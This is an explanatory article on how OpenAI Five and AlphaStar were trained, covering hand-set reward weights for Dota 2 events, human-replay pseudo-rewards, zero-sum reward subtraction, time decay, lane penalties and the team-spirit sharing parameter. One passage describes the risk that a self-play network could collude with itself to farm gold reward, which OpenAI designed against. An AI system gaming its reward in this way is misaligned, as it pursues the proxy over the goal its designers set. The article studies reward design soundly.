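# Hand-designed reward shaping and human-derived pseudo-rewards in Dota 2 and StarCraft II agents

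## The two games and the problem of rare rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program receives a numerical reward for its actions and changes so that actions that brought more reward become more likely. In 2018 and 2019, two laboratories applied this method to professional video games. OpenAI built OpenAI Five to play Dota 2, and DeepMind built AlphaStar to play StarCraft II. In both games, the only result that counts is winning or losing, which comes after many thousands of decisions. Both teams therefore added rewards that the programs could learn from during the game. OpenAI rewarded or penalized events in the game, such as earning gold or losing a hero. DeepMind kept the reward for winning or losing and added rewards for playing similarly to recorded human games.

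### Dota 2

In Dota 2, which Valve released in 2013, two teams of five players compete on a square map. Each team has a base in its own corner and wins by destroying the ancient, a large building in the enemy base. Every player controls one hero, a character with its own abilities. Three lanes connect the bases, and groups of weak computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march down them throughout the game, attacking any enemy they meet. Towers guard the lanes, and barracks inside each base produce the creeps. Heroes grow stronger through experience, which raises their level and improves their abilities, and through gold, which buys items. Killing creeps is the steady source of gold, but only the hero who lands the killing blow (the "last hit") collects it. A player can also "deny" the enemy by landing the last hit on a dying creep from their own side, which reduces the experience the opponents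 get from it. A hero who dies loses some gold and returns after a wait. A team that kills Roshan, a strong neutral monster, can win the Aegis, an item that revives its holder once. Each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings. A game takes about 45 minutes.

Gold, kills and towers all help a team win, but they don't guarantee it. A team can have more gold than its opponents and still lose the game when its ancient is destroyed.

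### StarCraft II

StarCraft II, which Blizzard Entertainment released in 2010, is usually played one against one, and each player runs an entire economy and army. Before the game, each player chooses one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units and buildings and call for different strategies. Players start with a small base and a few workers. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017), in *StarCraft II*, the paper that opened the game to machine-learning researchers, break a win into four steps: accumulate resources (minerals and a gas called vespene), construct production buildings, amass an army, and eliminate all of the opponent's buildings. A game lasts from a few minutes to an hour. Every early purchase uses up resources that could have gone elsewhere, so the order in which a player constructs the first units and buildings, called the build order, amounts to a strategy.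 A player who spends on workers early will have more resources later but a weaker army in the meantime. The player may not find out whether that was wise until the armies meet, and can't see the opponent's choices without sending a unit to look.

Even the first steps in this chain are hard to learn. In BuildMarines, one of the small training exercises released with the 2017 paper, a Terran player only has to produce basic soldiers called marines. According to *A Narration-based Reward Shaping Approach using Grounded Natural Language Commands* (2019), the agent must build workers, collect resources, build supply depots (which raise the number of units it may own), and build barracks (which train soldiers) before it can train marines. It gets no reward until it finishes its first marine. In 2019, the exercise was still an open challenge for standard reinforcement learning methods.

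### What the two agents achieved

On April 13, 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning Dota 2 world champions, by two games to none. From April 18 to 21, it won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) counts among these wins 3,140 games that human players abandoned, but the win rate is still about 99% without them. The agent played a restricted version of the game with 17 of the 117 heroes, and OpenAI removed a few items that let one player control several units.

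AlphaStar played anonymously on Battle.net, Blizzard's official matchmaking service, and reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three races. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report ratings of 6,275 for Protoss, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg, on a scale similar to chess Elo. That put it above 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server. But the final agent played only 30 games per race, and its opponents did not know they were facing it, so the ratings do not measure how it would do against people who had studied its habits. OpenAI's public games came closer to such a test, since anyone could come back and try again, and 29 teams won.

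### Policy, return, value and self-play

In both systems, a large neural network learns a *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible action based on what the player has observed so far. OpenAI Five applies its policy seven and a half times per second of game time. At each step, the network receives about 16,000 values describing the game and assigns probabilities to thousands of available actions, and the program picks one at random according to those probabilities. The randomness is needed for learning because a program that always did the same thing would never find out whether something else works better. Five copies of the same network control the five heroes.

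Training tries to increase the *return*, the sum of the rewards from the present moment to the end of the game. Most systems make later rewards count for less by multiplying them by a discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, once for every step of delay:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step t and $G_t$ is the return from that step on. Small changes in γ have large effects over a long game. At 0.9993, one of the values OpenAI used, a reward 1,000 steps away (a little over two minutes) keeps about half its weight, and one 20,000 steps away keeps less than a millionth. An agent with that discount factor and no reward except the final result would have almost no reward to learn from in the opening minutes.

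Both systems also learn a *value function*, which estimates the return the current policy will collect from a given situation onwards. If a game goes better after an action than the value function predicted, training makes that action more likely in similar situations, and less likely if it goes worse. This signal is much finer than the game's result, because the estimate can change at any moment of the game.

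The opponents come from *self-play*, in which the agent trains against copies of itself. OpenAI Five played its latest version in 80% of its training games and older versions in the other 20%. An equally strong opponent is useful when reward is rare because it keeps wins and losses roughly balanced, whereas an agent that lost every game would get the same result whatever it did. The older versions guard against forgetting how to beat earlier strategies. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a post announcing the results, gives the example of rock-paper-scissors, where an agent that favours rock loses to a successor that favours paper, which loses to one that favours scissors, until rock returns and no progress has been made. To avoid this, DeepMind trained a "league" of agents, including some whose only job was to find weaknesses in the others.

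### Credit assignment

Dota 2 runs at 30 frames per second and OpenAI Five acts on every fourth frame, so each hero makes about 20,000 decisions in a 45-minute game. A chess game usually lasts 80 moves and a Go game 150. A Dota 2 game ends in a win or a loss, and nobody can tell from that result alone which decisions mattered. Working out which earlier actions caused a later result is called the *credit assignment* problem.

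A training procedure could make every action in a won game more likely and every action in a lost game less likely. In any one game, this would reinforce the winner's blunders as much as its best moves. Over enough games it can still work, because good moves appear slightly more often in wins than in losses and the blunders cancel out. But the longer the game, the weaker the link between any one action and the result, and the more games the averaging takes. In Dota 2, it is also unclear which of a team's five heroes deserves the credit.

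A good value function shortens the wait for a useful training signal. Berner and colleagues added a small output to their network that predicted the agent's chance of winning, and examined its predictions for the first game against OG. The estimate dropped at around the fifth minute, when the human team killed three of the agent's heroes in quick succession. It rose to 95% at around the eighteenth, after the agent's team had killed three human heroes in a row and gathered in the middle lane. With estimates like these, a training procedure can credit the fight at minute eighteen without waiting for the ancient to fall. But the value function also has to learn from rewards, and if the only reward is the final result, its estimates at the start of training can't identify which situations are promising.

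StarCraft II adds the separate problem of finding good strategies in the first place. No method can assign credit to a plan the agent has never carried out. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it tries air units, it will use them badly at first and lose more, so training pushes it back to ground units. Random variation is very unlikely to produce the thousands of steps needed to build air units and then use them well. An AlphaStar agent has roughly 10^26 possible actions at each step, and DeepMind thought there was "almost no chance" of successful strategies emerging without some prior knowledge.

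The evidence only partly supports this pessimism. The agents that DeepMind trained on the full game of StarCraft II in 2017 made no significant progress, but they were first baselines, from a far smaller effort than AlphaStar. Berner and colleagues tested the question more directly in Dota 2, with a small-scale experiment in which winning and losing were the only rewards. To their surprise, the agent learned to beat a hand-written program consistently, though it needed far more experience to do so than an agent with the extra rewards. In Dota 2, rare rewards slowed learning but did not prevent it, at least up to that modest level.

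### Sparse rewards, shaped rewards and pseudo-rewards

A *sparse reward* is given only for the final result, as when someone learning to cook hears only whether the guests liked each dinner. It measures what the learner is trying to achieve, but a bad verdict could be the fault of the salt, the oven or the choice of dish. A *shaped reward* adds signals for events that a designer thinks lead towards the result, as when a teacher also gives marks for browning the onions or cutting cleanly. The learner improves faster, but may also start browning onions for dishes that need none. A *pseudo-reward* is any training reward that is not part of the game's result. In AlphaStar, it is a reward for matching a strategy sampled from human games, as if a teacher picked one menu from a good cook's notebook and gave marks for how closely the learner followed it, without judging the steps herself.

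StarCraft II has a ready-made score that could be used for shaping. The 2017 paper by Vinyals and colleagues offered researchers two rewards, the result (a win, tie or loss) and the change in the "Blizzard score", which adds up a player's current resources, researched upgrades, and living units and buildings. The score changes throughout the game and, according to the paper, correlates to some extent with winning. The same paper calls the result "the real reward that we care about", and it was also AlphaStar's main reward.

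OpenAI gave its agent a shaped reward, with a fixed amount for winning and set positive or negative amounts for gold, experience, deaths, destroyed towers and other events that players generally agree are good or bad. The team drew up the list at the start of the project, based on its members' familiarity with Dota 2, and made only minor changes when new versions of the game came out.

DeepMind first trained AlphaStar to imitate human players using 971,000 recorded games, then trained it further on the match result, with a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and no discount. To keep its play close to human play in this second stage, DeepMind added a pseudo-reward for following a sampled human strategy and a penalty when its action probabilities differed from those of the imitation-trained network.

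### Designer knowledge

Both answers give the agent *designer knowledge*, which is information about good play that people put in and the agent did not discover. The judgement that gold is worth having counts as designer knowledge, and so do 971,000 recorded games. The rules of the game do not count, because the agent encounters them by playing. OpenAI's limit of 17 heroes does not count either, because it makes the task smaller without revealing how to do it well.

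The two kinds of knowledge are hard to compare. OpenAI's rewards fit in a table of about twenty numbers, each an opinion that someone could dispute and change. DeepMind's recordings hold far more information, but nobody had to decide which play in them was good, beyond choosing games by players in roughly the top 22%. In the AlphaStar paper, Vinyals and colleagues describe OpenAI Five as trained on handcrafted rewards, with hard-coded sub-systems for parts of the game. Berner and colleagues accept the point about hard-coding, which their agent used for buying items, but reply that AlphaStar handled similar decisions, such as its build order, with statistics from human replays.

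## The scored events in OpenAI Five's reward

OpenAI's shaped reward was a list of about twenty events, each with a number attached. At every step of a training game, the program added up the numbers for the events that had just happened to a hero, adjusted the total, and used the result as that hero's reward. In the post announcing the system, OpenAI (2018) described the list as mostly metrics that human players follow to judge how they are doing, such as net worth, kills, deaths, assists and last hits.

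The team's own Dota 2 experts set the weights and had changed them only a handful of times by June 2018. Later adjustments are hard to date because Berner and colleagues' published log of the ten-month training run lists major changes to the game and the network but not adjustments to the reward.

### The weights in 2018 and 2019

OpenAI published the reward weights twice, first in June 2018, when the agent was beating amateur teams, and again in the December 2019 paper on the finished system. The first list belongs to a slightly older agent, since the training run that produced the champion agent began on June 30, 2018.

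| Event | Who receives it | June 2018 | December 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | Team | 2.5 | 5 |
| Enemy ancient falls | Team | 2.5 | no separate entry |
| Enemy ancient loses all its health | Team | 5 | 5 |
| Last enemy barracks falls ("megas") | Team | 4 | 4 |
| Barracks | Team | 6 | 6 |
| Tower, tier 1 (outermost) | Team | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Tower, tier 2 | Team | 3 | 3 |
| Tower, tier 3 | Team | 4.5 | 4.5 |
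| Tower, tier 4 (beside the ancient) | Team | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Shrine (a building that heals heroes) | Team | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Gaining the Aegis | Team | none | 5 |
| Courier dies | Team | none | −2 |
| Experience, per point | Solo | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Gold gained, per unit | Solo | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Gold spent without the courier, per unit | Solo | none | 0.0006 |
| Health, full bar | Solo | 2 | 2 |
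| Mana, full bar | Solo | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Last hit | Solo | +0.16 | −0.16 |
| Deny | Solo | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| Killing a hero | Solo | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Dying | Solo | −1 | −1 |
| Being in the wrong lane | Solo | −0.02 | −0.15 per second |

A solo entry applies only to the hero who took the action, while a team entry applies in full to each of the five heroes, so its total across the team is five times the listed value. A hero's death subtracts 1 from that hero's reward. The death of the courier, a unit that carries items from the shop to the heroes and can't fight, subtracts 2 from every hero's reward, or 10 across the team.

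Several differences between the two lists are only in bookkeeping. In 2018, each team had a score for every building it still owned, equal to a weight times (1 + 2 × the fraction of health remaining), and the reward was the change in that score. An outer tower with a weight of 0.75 was worth 2.25 at full health, 0.75 just before it fell, and nothing afterwards. The table above gives the totals. In 2019, Berner and colleagues described the same reward from the attackers' side, with two-thirds earned gradually as the building's health drops and the last third when it falls. In both versions, taking an outer tower down to half health is worth 0.75.

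The total reward for victory was also the same in both years, at 10 for each hero on the winning team. In 2018, it consisted of 5 for the ancient's health, 2.5 for its fall and a bonus of 2.5 for winning. In 2019, it consisted of 5 for the ancient's health and 5 for winning.

Even the lane penalty may not have changed. OpenAI Five acted 7.5 times per second, so if the 2018 penalty of 0.02 applied at every step, it added up to 0.15 per second and the two figures agree.

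That leaves five real changes. The reward for a deny fell from 0.2 to 0.15, the last-hit weight changed sign, and OpenAI added three entries. Two of the new entries, for winning the Aegis and losing a courier, followed changes in the game the agent played. In June 2018, the training games did not include Roshan, so nobody could win the Aegis. OpenAI announced in July that it had added him. The rules at that point still provided five couriers that no one could kill, so a penalty for losing one would have been pointless. On August 18, the team switched to a single courier that could be killed.

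### The sign of the last-hit weight

In 2018, the last-hit weight was a bonus of 0.16 on top of the reward for the gold and experience from the creep. In 2019, it was a deduction of 0.16. Berner and colleagues explained that gold and experience already bring a very high reward, so the deduction reduces the total for a last hit to about 0.4.

The numbers don't fit this explanation. At 0.006 per unit of gold, a creep worth 40 gold brings a reward of 0.24. Subtracting 0.16 leaves 0.08, while adding it gives exactly 0.40. For the total to be 0.4 after the deduction, the creep would also have to give 160 experience, far more than an ordinary lane creep does.

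Berner and colleagues printed the minus sign next to the total of 0.4 in both the first edition of the paper, in December 2019, and the edition of March 2021. The arithmetic suggests that the weight was still +0.16 and that the minus sign is a mistake. The explanation could have come by mistake from the entry for killing a hero, which has almost the same wording and really is negative. But it is also possible that OpenAI reversed the weight at some point and that the total of 0.4 is out of date. The published material isn't enough to settle this, and a last hit on a 40-gold creep is worth five times as much with the plus sign as with the minus sign.

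### Kills, gold and health

The agent receives a penalty of 0.6 for killing an enemy hero because a kill also brings a lot of gold and experience, which are rewarded separately. If a kill brings 300 gold and 300 experience, the agent receives 1.8 for the gold and 0.6 for the experience. The total of 2.4 seemed too high to the designers, so they subtracted 0.6, which leaves 1.8. The net reward is still positive as long as the kill brings more than 100 gold, or the equivalent in experience.

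Neither list has an entry for assists, although OpenAI named them among the metrics behind the reward. A hero who helps with a kill is rewarded only through the gold and experience the game gives to helpers. Since the deduction is a solo entry, it does not apply to the helper.

A hero earns reward for gaining gold and loses none when the gold is spent or lost. If spending did reduce the reward, buying an item for 2,000 gold would subtract 12 points, more than winning the game adds. OpenAI's hand-written purchasing program spends the heroes' gold throughout the game, so each purchase would cancel the reward for earning that gold, and the agent would have little reason to earn it. However, because only gains count, a hero who dies and drops some gold gets no direct penalty for losing it, and the penalty of 1 for dying has to account for that loss.

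The reward for spending gold is 0.0006 per unit, a tenth of the reward for gaining it, and applies only when the hero buys without using the courier. A hero who earns 1,000 gold receives a reward of 6, and another 0.6 for spending it all in person at a shop.

The reward for health follows a curve. Let x be the fraction of full health that a hero has left. Its value is

$$h(x) = \frac{x + 1 - (1-x)^4}{2}$$

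and the hero gains or loses twice the change in h. The function is 0 for a dead hero and 1 for a hero at full health, but in between it is not a straight line:

| Health lost | Reward lost on the curve | Reward lost if it were a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| From 100% to 75% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| From 75% to 50% | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| From 50% to 25% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| From 25% to 0% | 0.93 | 0.50 |

Losing the last quarter of a hero's health lowers the reward by almost four times as much as losing the first quarter. This fits the game, where a hero with 10% health can fight as well as one with 100% but is much easier to kill. Healing earns the reward back, and the same amount of healing earns more when the hero is closer to death. The designers chose this curve once and never adjusted it. The reward for mana, the energy that heroes use for their abilities, is linear. Using a third of a hero's mana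 lowers the reward by 0.25, and the hero recovers that reward as the mana returns.

The effect of any single weight is unknown. Berner and colleagues published experiments that removed all the extra rewards at once, varied how the heroes shared their rewards, and switched off the lane assignments. None changed only one weight, such as the one for gold. The team reports that its first choice of events "worked fairly well" and that it settled many details of the system for historical reasons or after preliminary tests.

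OpenAI Five also beat amateur teams in June 2018 despite a bug in its training code that gave heroes a large negative reward for reaching level 25. OpenAI found the bug afterwards and concluded that an agent can beat good human players even when its code contains serious undiscovered bugs. Heroes reach level 25 only late in a game, and the agent's matches that month lasted 15 to 32 minutes, so the penalty may rarely have applied in games of that length.

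### How many last hits equal a victory

The training code divides all rewards by a running estimate of their standard deviation, so only the ratios between reward values matter. These ratios are easy to see when each reward is expressed in last hits.

These figures exclude the adjustments described below and assume that each hero keeps its own reward. The last two columns use the two possible values of a last hit on a 40-gold creep, 0.40 with the plus sign and 0.08 with the minus sign.

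| Event | Calculation | Reward for one hero | In last hits at 0.40 | In last hits at 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hero kill (300 gold, 300 experience) | 1.8 + 0.6 − 0.6 | 1.8 | 4.5 | 22.5 |
| Losing an outer tower | −1.5 for its health, −0.75 for its fall | −2.25 | −5.6 | −28 |
| Victory | 5 + 5 | 10 | 25 | 125 |

With the plus sign, a hero needs only 25 last hits to earn as much reward as it gets for winning the game. In *More on Dota 2*, a post about an earlier one-on-one agent, OpenAI reported that its hand-written program could get 70 last hits in ten minutes on an empty lane. It estimated about 97 for its best trained agent and put the theoretical maximum at 101. Seventy last hits are worth 28 with the plus sign, at 0.40 each, which is almost three victories. With the minus sign they are worth 5.6, a little more than half a victory.

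The count is higher for the team as a whole, because all five heroes receive the 10 points for winning, 50 in total, while only one hero receives the reward for a last hit. A victory is therefore worth 125 last hits with the plus sign and 625 with the minus sign. Which count applies depends on how far the heroes share their rewards, which OpenAI controlled with a setting called team spirit.

The win is an even smaller share of the reward once buildings are counted. Before a team can attack the ancient, it has to destroy the three towers in at least one lane and the two towers beside the ancient. Those five towers are worth 2.25 + 3 + 4.5 + 2.25 + 2.25 = 14.25 to each hero, more than the ancient and the win together. Destroying two barracks in the same lane would add another 12. Most of the reward a team earns in winning a game of Dota 2 therefore comes before the win itself, as the designers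 intended.

### Subtracting the enemy team's reward

Only one team can win, but both teams can collect gold. Without a correction, two teams that left each other alone and killed creeps all game would both receive large rewards. This is a real danger in self-play because the same network controls both sides and could learn to cooperate with itself. To prevent it, OpenAI subtracted the average reward of the enemy team from each hero's reward:

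$$r_i' = r_i - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j \,\in\, \text{enemy team}} r_j$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward hero i has earned from the list, and $r_i'$ is what remains after the subtraction. The remaining rewards of all ten heroes always sum to zero. If every hero earns 100 gold, each receives 0.6 and loses 0.6, for a net reward of zero.

The earlier hero-kill example shows how the subtraction spreads the effects of an event. A victim who starts the fight at full health loses 2 for health and 1 for dying, and the killer earns 1.8.

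| Hero | From the list | Minus the enemy average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killer | 1.8 | +0.6 | 2.4 |
| Each of the killer's four teammates | 0 | +0.6 | 0.6 |
| Victim | −3 | −0.36 | −3.36 |
| Each of the victim's four teammates | 0 | −0.36 | −0.36 |

The killer's team gains 4.8 in total, and the victim's team loses 4.8. The list has no reward for damaging an enemy, but attackers still benefit, because the enemy's lost health lowers the average enemy reward that OpenAI subtracts from the attackers' rewards.

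The same mechanism rewards defence, although the list has no entry for saving a tower. When an outer tower falls, each attacker gains 2.25 and each defender loses 2.25, so a team that drives the attackers away avoids that loss. Once the value function has learned to expect the loss, training reinforces successful defence without the designers having to work out what good defending looks like.

The subtraction takes the same amount from all five heroes, so a hero that saves a tower alone gets no more credit than a teammate on the other side of the map. It also balances the teams' totals without balancing individual heroes' rewards. If one hero on each team earns 28 from last hits and the other four earn nothing, each team's average is 5.6. After the subtraction, the two heroes with the last hits have 22.4 each, and the other eight have −5.6 each. The teams are level, but a hero that maximizes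 only its own reward still has a strong reason to take the gold itself.

### Smaller rewards as the game goes on

Heroes become much more powerful during a game. A hero who struggles to kill one creep at the start may kill a whole group with a single ability at the end. The late game therefore produces far more reward than the early game, and without a correction the agent would learn mostly from the late game. That would be a problem because a team that plays the opening badly may never recover. OpenAI therefore reduced the rewards as the game went on, multiplying them by

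$$0.6^{\,T/10\text{ min}}$$

where T is the time since the start of the game. The factor falls by 40% every ten minutes and halves about every 13.6 minutes. At 45 minutes, about the length of an average game, it is 0.10, so events at that point count for a tenth of what they would have counted at the start.

In the 2018 version, OpenAI applied the factor to all rewards. In the later version, according to Berner and colleagues, it exempted the reward for winning or losing. The table shows the effect of that exemption, assuming that the 5 points for the ancient's health shrink like other rewards and that a last hit is worth 0.40 at the start.

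| Time | Factor | One last hit | One hero kill | Victory, 2018 rule | Victory, 2019 rule | Last hits per victory, 2019 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.80 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 25 |
| 10 min | 0.60 | 0.24 | 1.08 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 33 |
| 20 min | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.65 | 3.6 | 6.8 | 47 |
| 30 min | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 6.1 | 70 |
| 45 min | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 1.0 | 5.5 | 137 |

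Under the 2018 rule, a victory was always worth as much as 25 last hits made at the same moment. Under the 2019 rule, it was worth 25 last hits at the start of a game and 137 after 45 minutes, so the longer a game lasted, the more the result counted relative to the other rewards the agent could still collect.

For a choice in the opening, rewards for last hits can outweigh the reward for winning. A last hit at five minutes is worth 0.31 and a victory at 45 minutes is worth 5.5, so about 18 early last hits match a late victory, even before the discount factor reduces the victory's value.

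The weighting also gives the agent a reason to win quickly. Under the 2019 rule, a victory is worth 6.8 at 20 minutes and 5.5 at 45 minutes. Under the 2018 rule, the difference was twice as large, with values of 3.6 and 1.0. An outer tower is also worth more to each attacker if it falls early, 1.35 at ten minutes compared with 0.49 at thirty.

### Lane assignments

OpenAI added the last entry on the list, the penalty for being in the "wrong" lane, to make the agent try strategies it would otherwise have missed. Teams want gold, kills and towers in a real game, but no player wants to avoid a "wrong" lane for its own sake.

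At one stage of the project, the five heroes had learned to stay together in one lane and fight any opponent who came near. According to Berner and colleagues, this brought more reward in the short term but less in the long term, because the team gave up the resources in the other two lanes. The strategy was also hard to abandon, because a single hero who left the group would have done worse at first. AlphaStar faced the same problem with air units.

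OpenAI therefore assigned each hero a random selection of the three lanes at the start of every training game. Early in the game, a hero lost 0.15 reward per second while outside its assigned lanes. The penalty ended at a randomly chosen moment, after which the hero could go anywhere. At that rate, a hero would lose 0.4 in less than three seconds, enough to cancel the reward for a last hit, and 9 in a minute, almost as much as the reward for winning.

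The network received the lane assignments as input, so it could learn to play under each arrangement. In matches outside training, OpenAI allowed every hero in all three lanes, so the penalty shaped only what the agent experienced in training.

Roshan posed a similar problem. The Aegis is worth 5 to each hero, but Roshan easily killed the untrained heroes, so they learned to avoid him before they were strong enough to win. Here OpenAI changed the game, setting Roshan's health in each training game to a random value between zero and the normal amount, so that heroes sometimes found him almost dead and could learn the value of killing him.

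OpenAI kept both the lane assignments and the penalty in the finished system. But when Berner and colleagues trained agents with and without the assignments, they found little benefit from them and concluded that they may not have been necessary in the end. The experiment does not show whether the agent needed the assignments earlier, when its heroes were still walking down one lane together, because OpenAI had changed much else about the system by the time of the test.

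## Team spirit: how the five heroes shared reward

Subtracting the enemy team's reward balances the two teams, but it leaves open how five teammates divide what they earn. A hero rewarded only for its own kills and last hits has no reason to die so that a teammate can get a kill. OpenAI controlled this with a single number called team spirit, written τ (tau), which runs from 0 to 1:

$$r_i = (1-\tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar{\rho}$$

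Here $\rho_i$ is the reward hero i has earned, $\bar{\rho}$ is the average over the five heroes of its team, and $r_i$ is the reward the hero trains on. At τ = 0, every hero keeps what it earned, and at τ = 1, all five receive the same amount. The formula only moves reward between teammates, so the team's total is the same at every τ. Subtracting the enemy average before or after the sharing gives the same result.

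OpenAI relied mainly on reward to produce teamwork. In June 2018, according to OpenAI, the heroes' networks had no explicit communication channel. The final version pooled part of the five networks' processed observations, but the heroes still could not send each other messages.

### A sacrifice at three settings

Suppose hero B starts a fight, draws the enemy's attacks and dies, while hero A kills an enemy hero. Both dead heroes began at full health, so each loses 3 points of reward (2 for health and 1 for dying). A's kill brings 300 gold and 300 experience, worth 1.8 after the deduction for kills. B is a weaker hero, so B's killer gets 200 gold and 100 experience, worth 0.8. The enemy team's average is (0.8 − 3) / 5 = −0.44, and subtracting it adds 0.44 to the reward of every hero on A and B's team.

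| Hero | τ = 0 | τ = 0.3 | τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, who gets the kill | 2.24 | 1.63 | 0.20 |
| B, who dies | −2.56 | −1.73 | 0.20 |
| Each of the other three | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.20 |

The exchange is worth 1.0 to the team in every column. At τ = 0, training would still make B less likely to start such a fight. At τ = 0.3, B still loses, but about a third less. B gains from the exchange only when τ is above 0.93. That threshold falls to 0.83 if the training program counted a hero's return to life as healing, because both dead heroes would then recover the 2 points for health.

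These sums count only the immediate reward. If the fight also allows the team to destroy an outer tower, each of the five heroes receives 2.25 more at any value of τ, because the whole team is rewarded for towers. B's loss at τ = 0 then shrinks to 0.31, and B has a net gain once τ passes about 0.11. The reward list therefore encouraged some sacrifices even with very little sharing. Team spirit mattered most when the benefit of a sacrifice went to one teammate as gold or experience.

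### Why team entries count five times as much

Sharing divides solo rewards among the five heroes but leaves team rewards unchanged. At τ = 1, each hero receives 0.08 for a last hit worth 0.40, but the full 2.25 for an outer tower. As Berner and colleagues point out, a team reward then counts five times as much as a solo reward of the same size. Raising τ therefore changed the relative value of events, even though OpenAI did not change the list of rewards.

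At team spirit τ, a hero who earns a solo reward keeps a fraction 1 − 0.8τ of it, and each teammate gets 0.2τ. The last column below shows how many last hits a hero must make to match the 10 points for winning, at 0.40 per last hit and ignoring the reduction in reward over game time.

| τ | Kept by the hero who earned it | Received by each teammate | Last hits equal to a victory |
|---|---|---|---|
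| 0 | 100% | 0% | 25 |
| 0.3 | 76% | 6% | 33 |
| 0.8 | 36% | 16% | 69 |
| 0.97 | 22% | 19% | 112 |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 125 |

A higher τ therefore moved the agent's training reward closer to the real goal by removing the heroes' reason to compete with each other for gold and by making gold less valuable compared with towers and winning.

### The cost of sharing early

A Dota 2 team wins or loses together, so OpenAI ultimately wanted τ = 1, with reward fully shared. But an untrained hero learns little from a shared reward. If it misses a last hit while a teammate across the map kills someone, its reward goes up anyway, and training reinforces whatever it was doing. Berner and colleagues found that a lower τ early in training reduced the variance of the gradient, so the calculated direction for changing the network jumped around less from one batch of games to the next. The lower τ gave heroes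 a clearer signal about their individual skills in a fight.

A simple calculation shows how large this effect could be. Assume that the five heroes' rewards fluctuate independently and by the same amount, and that an action affects only the reward of the hero who takes it. At τ = 1, the action's effect on that hero's reward shrinks to a fifth, but the random fluctuation shrinks only to about 45%, because averaging five independent quantities divides it by √5. The hero then needs five times as much experience to detect the action's effect as it would with no sharing. It needs about 2% more at τ = 0.3, 11% more at 0.5 and 79% more at 0.8. Real heroes fight together, so their rewards aren't independent and these figures are only a rough guide. But they suggest that a little sharing barely increases the experience needed, and that most of the increase comes near τ = 1.

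### The schedules

OpenAI's answer was to start with a low τ and raise it during training. It published several different schedules:

| Agent | τ at the start | τ at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Agent of June 2018, in the detailed reward description | 0.2 | 0.97 |
| The same agent, in the announcement post | 0 | 1 |
| OpenAI Five, June 2018 to April 2019 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Rerun, 2019 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The first two rows probably describe the same schedule, with rounded figures in the announcement. The third belongs to the run that produced the champion agent. Berner and colleagues don't give the date when τ reached 1 in that run, but they say this was before they added the item Divine Rapier, which happened on November 28, 2018, according to their log. The agent therefore trained with fully shared reward for at least the last four and a half months before it played OG.

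Rerun was the second agent, which OpenAI trained from scratch in the final version of the game. The team raised its team spirit (τ) over one or two days, starting on day 13, when the agent had a TrueSkill rating of 210. On this scale, a random player has a rating of 0, OpenAI's hand-written program about 105, and the agent that beat OG 254. The team planned to raise τ further, to 1.0, but stopped training after Rerun overtook OpenAI Five. Rerun won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five.

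So an agent could surpass champion level without ever training on a fully shared reward. At Rerun's final setting of 0.8, hero B in the example above would still lose 0.35 by sacrificing itself. Rerun's success doesn't show that 0.8 is better than 1.0, because Rerun also had the final game rules and network from its first day, while OpenAI Five had to adapt to more than twenty major changes.

Rerun's reward and rating fell when its agents began using Divine Rapier, an item that a hero drops on death and any ally or enemy can pick up. When OpenAI repeated the experiment without the item, the rating kept rising. Berner and colleagues suspect that the original agent avoided this problem because its τ was already 1 when the item became available. When a valuable item passes between allies, the heroes' individual rewards can swing sharply while the team average stays steadier, so a low τ would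 make rewards harder for the value function to predict. They did not test this explanation.

### What OpenAI tested

OpenAI has not published an experiment that isolates the effect of raising τ during training. Such an experiment would need at least two long runs that are identical except that τ rises in one and stays constant in the other.

The closest evidence is a comparison of agents early in training, each with a different fixed τ. Up to a TrueSkill of about 125, the agent with τ = 0 learned fastest. The agents with 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook it, and 0.5 gave the greatest speedup in reaching ratings of 150 and 175. The best τ rose as the agents improved, which supports the idea behind the schedule, but the comparison ended at 175, well below the rating of 210 at which Rerun began to raise τ. OpenAI hypothesized that τ = 1 would be best later in training.

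OpenAI also briefly tried varying τ between games, which Berner and colleagues describe under the title "Zero Team Spirit Embedding" in an appendix of "bloopers". Each training game used one of four τ values, picked at random, and the agent received a set of 128 learned numbers that identified the value. The team hoped that mixing selfish and selfless games would make the agent explore different styles of play, but it soon decided that this wasn't helping and went back to a single τ. Its tools for modifying a trained network couldn't easily remove inputs, so one set of 128 numbers stayed in the network permanently. These numbers no longer changed from game to game, so they should have had no special role.

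Later, a team member who was debugging something else replaced all 128 numbers with zeros, and the modified agent won about 55% of its games against the unmodified one. Random changes to the same numbers always made the agent worse. OpenAI never found out why zero was special, but it explained that training had missed the improvement because the modified agent won more often while collecting about the same shaped reward. The episode is weak evidence about team spirit because the trial of random τ values was so short. It shows that two versions of the agent could have different win rates while earning similar amounts of the reward that training optimized.

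### Later work on mixing individual and team reward

Other researchers adopted the idea more readily than they tested it. *Lucy-SKG* (2023), which describes an agent for the car-football game Rocket League, uses a similar team spirit factor. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) credits that project with ablation studies (experiments that remove one component at a time), but these concern other components. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) trains teams of language models on their own reward plus a team reward multiplied by a constant α, which is the same for every task.

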